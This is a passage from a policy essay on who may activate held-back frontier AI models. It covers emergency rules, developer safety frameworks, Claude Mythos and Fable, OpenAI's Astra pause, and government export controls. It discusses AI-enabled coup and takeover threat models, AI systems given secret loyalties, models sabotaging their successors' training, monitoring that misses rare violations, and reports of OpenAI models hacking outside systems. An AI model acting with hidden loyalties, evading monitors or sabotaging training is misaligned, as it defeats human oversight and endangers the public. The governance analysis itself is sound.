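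This also raises the risk of failed activation. If a new attack begins on 13 April, the defence cannot start until 70 members vote for it. Six weeks earlier, the panel could have started it in minutes. Most legislators would probably vote for it if the attack was serious, but they would first have to meet. The government can reduce this risk by keeping simple defences, such as disconnecting its own machines, outside the scheme.

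The log also needs planning, because an agent that takes 400 actions a minute would produce about 8 million entries in 14 days, more than any judge could read. If 1% of the actions broke the rules, a random sample of 300 entries would have a 95% chance of including at least one violation. If only one action in 10,000 broke them, there would be about 800 violations, but a sample of that size would have a 97% chance of missing them all. Random checks can therefore detect frequent violations but are likely to miss a rare, serious one. The recording equipment should also flag every connection to a network outside the declaration, and the court should be able to stop the system within a day of seeing one.

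### When nobody has to obey the end date

On 12 April the head of the cyber defence agency might refuse to stop the system. Today that would probably fail, because the engineers could stop work and the police could enter the building. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this protection. Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, some of whom may refuse orders, but AI systems that replace those people might obey one person.

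The report describes three dangers. A leader could openly make AI systems loyal to him alone, for example by having military robots put his orders above the law. Someone inside an AI project could give its systems a secret loyalty, which those systems could pass on to the successors they help design. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover, design weapons or break into the army's computers.

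A held-back system is by definition close to the last of these, because very few people can use it. An emergency gives those people a lawful reason to turn it on and connect it to important networks. Like Sulla, they would have a force that obeys them. Unlike Sulla's dictatorship, the activation would have an end date, but only people outside that group would want to enforce it.

In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson suggested that a coup could succeed with only 10% of AI systems loyal to it if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. That is a guess, but it shows a problem with telling AI systems to stay out of political disputes, because their inaction would help whoever moved first. Davidson was also not confident that existing American law would forbid a robot army that simply followed the president, although he thought the Constitution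 was clearly meant to prevent this.

Better alignment, in the sense of getting an AI to do what its user wants, does not solve the problem, because an agency head who wanted to misuse an emergency activation would need a system that faithfully follows him.

Among other objections, readers of the report's summary on the forum LessWrong argued that an AI takeover would be far worse than a human one. If a human coup is a tenth as bad and would end the race that makes an AI takeover likely, preventing the coup could do more harm than good. One reply was that a coup leader would have to trust AI systems with enormous power while most people opposed him, which would make it easier for those systems to take over, and that independent audits for hidden loyalties would help against both dangers. This seems right about audits, but other safeguards could reduce one risk and increase the other.

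Another reader worried that leaders would use the danger of a coup as an excuse to put their allies in charge of AI companies. The cross-country evidence on pretexts makes this a serious concern, and a reason to divide the safeguards among several bodies and give the opposition a share of them, instead of creating one powerful body.

Other readers pointed out that hackers could seize a system even if its lawful controllers were honest, and that developers could avoid making models that obey every request. One of the report's defenders thought the second point plausible. A company could train its models to refuse to help with a coup, and make less restricted versions only for particular tests. But a model that judges for itself which orders are legitimate might refuse a lawful order in a real emergency, or be hard to correct if its values were wrong.

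The report concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argues that some are beyond one person's reach and that leaders may never consider a coup if they see no clear opportunity. The operator of a 14-day activation should therefore not control its end date. The system could need a new digital permission every few hours from equipment that the panel controls, in a building that the agency does not guard. Outside engineers would have to check that the system stops if permission is not renewed. Nguyen warns that the controls can themselves become a centre of unaccountable power. Withholding permission during an attack could disable the country's defences, so no single panel member should be able to do it.

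How soon any of this could happen is uncertain. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 essay, argues that Claude Mythos already reduces the number of people needed to cause targeted disruption. Disrupting a government is much easier than replacing one, which would still take many people as long as the army and police are human.

Davidson also worries about coups by companies, though he calls this more speculative because there is little precedent. He knew of no weapons manufacturer that had used its own products to seize power. Manufacturers need soldiers to operate their weapons, and each supplies only part of what an army uses. A company whose AI ran most of a country's weapons would face neither obstacle, and a legislature's vote to end an emergency would take effect only if that company cooperated.

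## How AI companies decide today

That company does not exist yet, but a handful of AI developers already decide, mostly on their own, who may use the most capable models and for what. Each has a written safety policy that covers product launches and internal use rather than emergencies. These policies are the closest thing to activation rules that anyone follows today.

### Who signs

The table compares three companies using OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) records changes to its policy in a public log.

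| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Its own staff | Its own staff, sometimes with outside testers | Its own staff, with outside experts as needed |
| Who advises | Staff and outside experts | Safety Advisory Group | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (rules before February 2026) | Chief executive or a delegate | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
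| Who can overturn | The board, which can replace the chief executive | The board | Not stated |
| Internal use | 14-day wait before capabilities research, as an experiment | Same chain, for agents that substantially advance the frontier | Review of high-risk internal use, for some dangers only |

Like the advisers on a nuclear conference call, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can make recommendations but cannot block a decision. Under the framework it cannot "filibuster", so the chief executive may decide without it. The chief executive or a delegate also appoints its members to one-year terms.

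The board has more power than a president's advisers because it may reverse the decision. OpenAI's update for the Paris AI summit (2025) added that the board's safety committee could delay a release until the company had resolved any safety concerns. But a release goes ahead unless the directors intervene, much as a US national emergency continues unless Congress ends it. If they intervene a week after the release, OpenAI can cut off customers' access to the model but cannot undo what those customers have already done with it.

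Google does not name the people who must accept the remaining risk, so an outsider checking whether a release had the right approval would not know whom to ask. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of Google's framework, finds that the governance section is thin and that the framework relies too heavily on internal judgment.

Before February 2026, Anthropic's rules required two people to agree: the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the responsible scaling officer, who from October 2024 was Jared Kaplan. Both men are co-founders and likely to share many blind spots, so Kaplan's signature probably added less protection than an outsider's would have. Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also let staff report breaches to the officer anonymously.

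The February rewrite introduced regular reports on the risks of all Anthropic's deployed models. Since April an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has been able to request external reviews of these reports, and the reviewers need its approval. The trust also gets regular briefings, but none of the changes in Anthropic's log gives it a vote on a particular model.

### Approval for internal use

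OpenAI's framework puts "significant agents deployed only internally" through the same approval chain as a public release if they are a substantial advance. The company has no separate sign-off for internal use. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, allows internal use of a model once the remaining risk is acceptable.

Google's rule for internal use depends on the type of danger. Google DeepMind (2025) extended its reviews to large internal deployments of models that are good at AI research. The 2026 framework requires approval for high-risk internal use if a model could greatly speed up AI research or might evade human oversight. If the only danger is misuse, such as help with a cyberattack, the company requires this approval just for external release. It reasons that background checks and access restrictions deal with dishonest insiders. The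 unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview in April, which reportedly involved someone at a contractor, is a reason to doubt that these measures are enough.

An internal activation can also go wrong after approval, as with the unreleased OpenAI model that posted to GitHub. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company's tests had missed the failures that appeared in limited internal use. Before restoring some access, OpenAI turned those failures into new tests and added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions. Regulators had no formal role in any of these decisions.

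### OpenAI's rules and Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply the strictest part of its framework for the first time. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The 2025 framework required the company to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

On 7 August OpenAI concluded that a coming model, Astra, might be at that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning (the stage in which a model learns from rewards for what it does) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold. Some work on Astra continued on better-isolated computers, and many other jobs stayed paused until engineers could move them.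 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. By November the public could use a version of the model.

OpenAI's pause is good evidence that a company will accept some delay. The new monitoring also took a lot of computing power, equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models used. But OpenAI wrote the missing safeguard standard itself and then judged its own compliance. The pause also came after its models had broken into Hugging Face, and the company acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools.

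The new alarm procedure sensibly makes pausing the default. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams get an urgent alert and should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. By November, OpenAI could also stop the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

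The 35 seconds are a small part of the total time. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting concerning activity, and the teams then have up to 30 minutes to investigate. An agent taking 400 actions a minute could take 24,000 in that hour. An automatic stop would be safer for anything that reaches an outside network, and OpenAI has reportedly installed one for training.

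The policy also depends on the people who apply it. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how the company began letting outside assessors work on site in November. The assessors come from four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, and examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They may be able to settle disputes like the one over the team, but they do not approve models.

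OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would move the decision to an earlier point, when a model has had less chance to do harm.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic's ownership affects who could overrule its chief executive. The company described the arrangement in its 26 October 2026 filing, before selling shares to the public, and *Fortune* reported the terms.

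The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote, and the seven co-founders hold it through a company they jointly own. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends if the number of them in the holding company stays below three for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

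Management, not the trust or the shareholders, gives the order to activate a model. The board can countermand that order or dismiss the chief executive, and the trust chooses most of the board. To stop a model against management's wishes, the trustees might first have to replace directors, and the new directors would then have to act. This process would be too slow to stop a launch that is minutes away, but it could be fast enough for a decision that takes months, such as whether to keep withholding a model or publish its weights.

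The founders' share protects management equally from investors who want a model released sooner to make money and from investors who want a model turned off. Amodei is one of the founders, so the person most likely to give an order also holds part of the largest block of votes.

The trust is therefore the main check from outside the founders' circle. It would be much stronger if the most dangerous activations needed its consent in advance. The first things to consider in judging how long this check will last are who can amend the trust's powers and whether the founders' votes count towards an amendment.

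### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The clearest case of a company holding back a model began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the general public. In testing, the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. That skill can help both defenders who repair flaws and attackers who use them to break in.

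Anthropic instead gave about 50 organisations access for defensive work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The eleven named partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others also built or maintained critical software. They could search their own programs and open-source ones for flaws, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

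Anthropic chose the users. It discussed the model with American officials, but no law required their approval, and the White House objected only later, when the company wanted to widen access. Anthropic selected organisations mainly by how many other people depended on their software. This makes sense, because one repair to Windows or Linux can protect millions of computers. But it meant that a hospital had to wait for its suppliers to find and fix the flaws in its equipment before it could install the repairs.

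At least four of the named partners, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had invested in Anthropic or agreed to. Any reasonable list would include them, so this does not show favouritism. But a public agency handing out something this valuable would normally have to publish its criteria, declare such interests and hear appeals from those it turned down.

Anthropic also said that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. Management therefore made the best-known decision to withhold a model on its own judgment, outside the formal thresholds. This counts in favour of relying on judgment, because the written rules would have allowed a release that the company thought dangerous. But it also means that management could have lifted the restriction just as freely.

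Too much restriction would also have been a mistake. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders may have better AI than attackers. Flaws that nobody repairs in that time will remain when attackers catch up. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may need the model as much as Microsoft does, and is easier to overlook.

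Glasswing put Mythos on the third rung of the activation ladder, release to chosen outside users. Under Google's framework, a company could skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk release to "a small number of trusted testers". Google itself would decide whether fifty organisations and their staff counted as a small number.

### The holds of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced three voluntary restrictions on Anthropic's own work:

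- The company delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, to January. Smaller research continued, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work on making models more powerful.

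Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait would slow AI development more than the six-week delay to pretraining. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, full automation of AI research would come a median of about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The difference is plausible because researchers can keep improving their methods while the large training run is on hold, whereas the 14-day wait slows them down with every new model. These forecasts come from one group's model and have wide uncertainty.

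The holds also apply to different stages of use. Anthropic could be using a new model for its research after 14 days while the public waited much longer. The longer public wait addresses misuse by customers, but it does much less to address staff fears that some unreleased models are hard to control.

Nobody outside the company can enforce any of the three. In April Anthropic added a line to its policy confirming that it may pause development whenever it sees fit, even if the policy does not require it. The company is equally free to resume. Amodei writes that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead to follow its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes does not. Both can be true, and a rival or regulator could not safely base its plans on a restriction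 given that record.

### The White House Accord

Two months earlier, on 29 September, six companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's new name for AI. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks that it asks for:

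1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves during training and use, and guard against unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the people in the other layers.

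The fourth layer could make the most difference, because auditors would report to the directors without going through the chief executive. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A board committee with its own source of information might have heard those warnings.

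But the accord creates no legal duty, and an activation needs no approval from anyone in the four layers. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, praised them for "accepting responsibility". Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start". The text allows for later laws, which may build on what the companies agreed to.

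### Starlink near Crimea

A private company has already had to decide whether to activate a capability in a war. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's forces came to depend on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. That September, Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The drones lost their connection and the attack failed.

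In *Elon Musk* (2023), the biographer Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off Starlink coverage near the Crimean coast. Isaacson corrected this within days of the first reports. The Ukrainians had thought coverage there was on, and when they learned it was not, they urgently asked Musk to enable it. He refused, saying that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in "a major act of war". He later added that American sanctions prevented service there without the government's approval, and that he would have obeyed an order from President Joe Biden.

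The corrected story is closer to the problem of a held-back AI system than the original, because Musk declined to turn something on. Ukraine would call that a failed activation, while Musk thought he had avoided a wrongful one that might have led to nuclear war. Ukrainian drones attacked ships at Sevastopol that October, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This is some evidence that he overestimated the danger, though the earlier attack might have done more damage if it had succeeded.

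Musk knew what his satellites could do, but he was poorly placed to judge how Russia would respond. Governments often get this wrong too, but they can consult intelligence services and diplomats, and they can be voted out. The Ukrainians could not appeal to anyone above Musk at SpaceX.

### Should companies hold this power?

Supporters of company control can point out that the developer knows the system best. OpenAI's staff found faults in their long-running model that the tests had missed, and a ministry reading a report would probably have found them later or not at all. A company can also act quickly, since its engineers can shut off its servers without waiting for a court. And a company that can refuse makes it harder for a government to use a powerful AI against its own citizens, much as soldiers who may refuse an order make a coup harder.

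These arguments support giving companies different powers, but none shows that a company should be able to order a dangerous activation by itself. A company's knowledge of its system is a reason to have it assess and operate that system. Speed is a strong reason to let a company stop a system, but starting one that affects outsiders can usually wait for a second opinion. The danger of state abuse justifies giving a company the power to refuse.

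The main objection to letting companies decide is that the public has not given them this authority, even though people outside the companies may be harmed. Companies also profit from activation. Lifland expects serious problems with letting the government block models, but prefers that to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own activities in the public interest.

The companies' safety policies also account for competition. OpenAI's policy allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first confirm what the rival has done, conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. Google also takes rivals' weaker protections into account when it judges how much risk a release would add. This is reasonable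 for one release, since withholding a model does little good if a similar one is freely available. But if each company lowers its safeguards to just above the weakest competitor's, the total risk can become much larger than any of them would have accepted at the start.

Secrecy makes all this harder to correct, because outsiders cannot check a company's reasons for using a model internally against test results it has not published. OpenAI itself now asks for stronger public institutions that would test models before deployment and support independent assessments, and its request is a fairly good argument against leaving the decision to companies.

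### Release it or stop using it

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that no developer should use a model to build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. This rule would make keeping a model internal much less attractive. Developers could still take time to add safeguards before release. They could also make the public version refuse advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it to catch up during the 90 days.

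Patel mainly argues that if a company does not trust its controls enough to let customers use a model, it should not let the model help design a more powerful one. A model that builds its successor could poison the training data or leave security holes for the successor to use. Patel compares current practice to deciding that a dog is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with a baby.

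Patel also expects the gap between internal and public models to grow. Releasing a model takes legal work, filters and products, which slow research. Each release may also anger people who fear for their jobs. A company that hopes to build superintelligence first may decide that sales of its current model are not worth the trouble. Under the 90-day rule, it would have to release the model anyway or stop using it for research. The public and the government would then see what the AI could do before its developer moved on to the next model.

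The proposal conflicts with holding anything back. Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 January 2027 and needs 60 days to build its misuse filters:

| Rule | Earliest use for building a successor |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | 15 January |
| A 90-day wait with no public release | 1 April |
| Patel's rule, with release after 60 days | 31 May |
| Patel's rule, with no release | Never |

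Under Patel's rule, each extra week spent on the filters delays research by a week, so a company in a race would be tempted to release the model before the filters were ready. The rule would reduce the risk of wrongful activation inside the company partly by raising that risk outside it. If Congress had applied the rule in December 2026, Anthropic could not have withheld new models from the public and used them to develop better ones two weeks later.

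Patel replies that making a model safe for the public is only part of what a company must do before trusting it to work on its successor. This is convincing for monitoring, since a monitor that misses a customer building a weapon might also miss a model sabotaging its own training. It is less convincing for misuse, because a public model has to withstand millions of strangers, some of whom want to build weapons, while a company can vet the few thousand employees who use an internal one. A model could therefore be reasonably safe for internal use but not for public release.

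Patel would let a company use Claude Mythos for research once Claude Fable, its public counterpart, had been out for 90 days. But if Fable has more restrictions than Mythos, the company will learn less from those 90 days about how Mythos behaves without them.

A company could still keep a purely defensive model in reserve, as long as it never used that model to build another. For models too dangerous to release, outside evaluators with full access could test them in place of the public. They would see the version the developer uses, but a few dozen evaluators would find fewer faults than millions of users, and voters would still not know what the model could do.

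## What governments can order AI companies to do

A government that disagrees with a company's decision about a model can try to forbid an activation or to compel one. In 2026 the Trump administration blocked or discouraged several activations, sometimes under a statute and sometimes by asking. It also punished Anthropic for refusing certain military uses. Forbidding an activation is much easier than compelling one, because a company only has to cut off its customers to obey a ban, but to run a model for the government it has to provide engineers, computers and perhaps a different version of the model.

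### Objecting without a law

In April Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organisations to the roughly 50 that could use Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The White House told the company it opposed the plan, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials were worried about security. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that they also thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors.

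The security concern was reasonable, since outsiders had already gained access to the model that month and every new organisation adds people who could leak access. The capacity concern is more awkward because the National Security Agency (NSA) was already a user, and a customer has a conflict of interest when it can limit how many others its supplier serves.

No statute made the objection binding, and it didn't last long. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access by early June.

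### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which told officials to design a voluntary procedure within 60 days:

1. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, using classified tests of the model's ability to attack computers.
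2. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government work together to choose the partners who get early access.

Trump had declined to sign a very similar order less than two weeks earlier. The only substantive difference was that the earlier draft allowed 90 days of access, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The firm also warned that officials could use the review to extract concessions, and that a classified threshold would let them change the review's scope without telling the public.

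The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The section therefore creates no new power to block a model, but another clause preserves the powers departments already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those existing powers ten days later.

### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and that nobody had objected.

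Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was on a call with White House officials about another matter. He mentioned that his researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards, and the officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Fortune, 2026). Jassy told Bessent that day and added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every frontier model. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

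On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, without explaining the threat. At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, requiring Anthropic to have a licence before any foreign national could use either version, even someone living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody, and by about 10 p.m. both versions were unavailable worldwide.

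In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The letter also exempted foreign employees of Anthropic and of the partners. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

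### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce has often sent such letters to block chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

The letter relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The ban also covered Canadians, which makes that regulation an odd basis for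 it.

It is also doubtful that a customer who types a question and reads the reply has received an export, because the model's weights never leave Anthropic's computers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked this power.

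The government's best reply may be that a model can be distilled, meaning that someone can ask it a huge number of questions and train a new model on the answers. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, finds this unconvincing. Engineers can also partly reconstruct source code from a finished program, but the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States excludes finished programs.

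In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers the legal framework at least plausible. He suggests that a model's answer could itself be controlled technology if it helped someone build a cyberweapon. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers. The government's case is strongest for foreign employees who can access the weights, because the weights are the technology itself. Those employees may include the people who would have to repair the safeguards.

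### How dangerous was the bypass?

Amazon's researchers got Fable to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the flaws the company had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. The company wrote that recalling a product over such a narrow bypass would essentially halt all new frontier releases if regulators did the same to everyone.

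Anthropic's later tests support this. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit. Anthropic obviously wanted this result, but Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and also thought the government's response was out of proportion to it.

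Officials thought Anthropic had refused to take a warning seriously. David Sacks said that the bypass gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. Another official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. This argument has some force because Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so only the safeguards keep the public from Mythos's full abilities. Anthropic itself expected that somebody would eventually find a way past all of the safeguards, and a small gap in them could have been a sign of a larger one.

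However, Amazon's report did not show a larger one, and the remedy was poorly matched to the danger. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while an allied government's cyber defence agency would have lost access.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against the restrictions. It had more than 40 signatories within two days, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and nearly 150 by 16 June. The signatories argued that the government had taken the best tools away from defenders while attackers could get similar help elsewhere. Stamos said the White House seemed to have been alarmed by Fable's ability to demonstrate that a flaw was real, which defenders need in order to repair it. Only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks.

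Some signatories work for companies that sell security products, so they had a commercial interest in the model. But their letter also points to a problem that is easy to miss, which is that forbidding an activation can itself cause a failed activation by leaving people without a model they needed for defence.

### Notice, reasons, evidence and appeal

Anthropic had at most a few hours' notice, although the government had known about the launch in advance. Short notice is sometimes unavoidable, and officials say they first asked the company to act voluntarily. But 90 minutes is not enough time to retrain a safeguard, and Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (2026) reports that the open letter's signatories wanted companies to have "appropriate time" to remediate.

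The government gave little justification. Lutnick cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence but gave no details of the bypass. The public could not read his letter until Bloomberg published it four days later. Keeping the technique from the public was sensible because attackers could copy it, but that did not justify withholding the details from Anthropic, which had to repair the fault.

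The evidence was mostly a report from Amazon, which had conflicting interests because it is a major investor in Anthropic and also sells its own AI models. A government laboratory could have run the same requests through other public models within hours. If officials did this before the directive, they did not publish the results.

The right to appeal was the weakest of all. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the law under which courts usually review agency decisions, so a challenger has to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026), but Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

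Four Members of Congress (2026), two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. They asked what evidence the department had used, whether it had compared Fable with other models and who in the administration could restore access. Anthropic should have been able to learn these things from the directive itself.

The administration corrected course within three weeks, and Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to important models, a share of its computing power for testing and research, and staff to work on shared priorities. The order of 2 June had made early access voluntary, but Anthropic had a strong reason to offer it after losing its best product for 18 days.

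A better procedure would set different rules for short and long holds. If an official could suspend a model for two or three days on weak evidence, testers would have time to find out whether the danger was real and whether other models shared it. Keeping the model off after that should require written reasons, a comparison with other models and approval from someone who had not ordered the hold.

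### A request that was hard to refuse

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 during the same two weeks, and two White House offices asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a launch beforehand, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, but wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

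The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The model went on general release on 9 July, about two weeks after its limited launch. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

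That is legally correct, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic after it turned down an informal request. Someone familiar with the Fable case had already called the result a "de-facto licensing regime". An informal system is quick and can adapt to each model, but it is hard to hold anyone responsible for it. If the White House says the company decided and the company says the White House asked, a customer or a court has no decision to examine.

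### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. During talks to renew a contract, the company asked that the military not use them for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use and argued that laws and military policies already covered these concerns, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*.

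The Pentagon has a good argument that an elected government, not its supplier, should decide how to fight within the law. Elon Musk's refusal to extend Starlink coverage near Crimea shows why a military would not want to rely on a supplier's judgment. But the Pentagon can rewrite its own policies, including its rules on autonomous weapons, while changing a restriction in a contract requires both sides to agree.

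After the talks failed, Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. This label is meant for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage, and the government had almost never applied it to an American company. Hegseth used two statutes, so Anthropic had to fight two cases. Anthropic (2026) noted in its brief for one of them that it did not receive a determination dated 3 March until 19 March.

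In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation on 26 March. She found evidence that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in the press, which she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But an appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to pause the other, though it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at a hearing in May, two of the court's three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all.

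On 27 August Lin ruled that the designation before her was unlawful. She wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for punishing critics (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The government can appeal, and as a trial judge in California she cannot settle the Washington case, which concerns a different statute.

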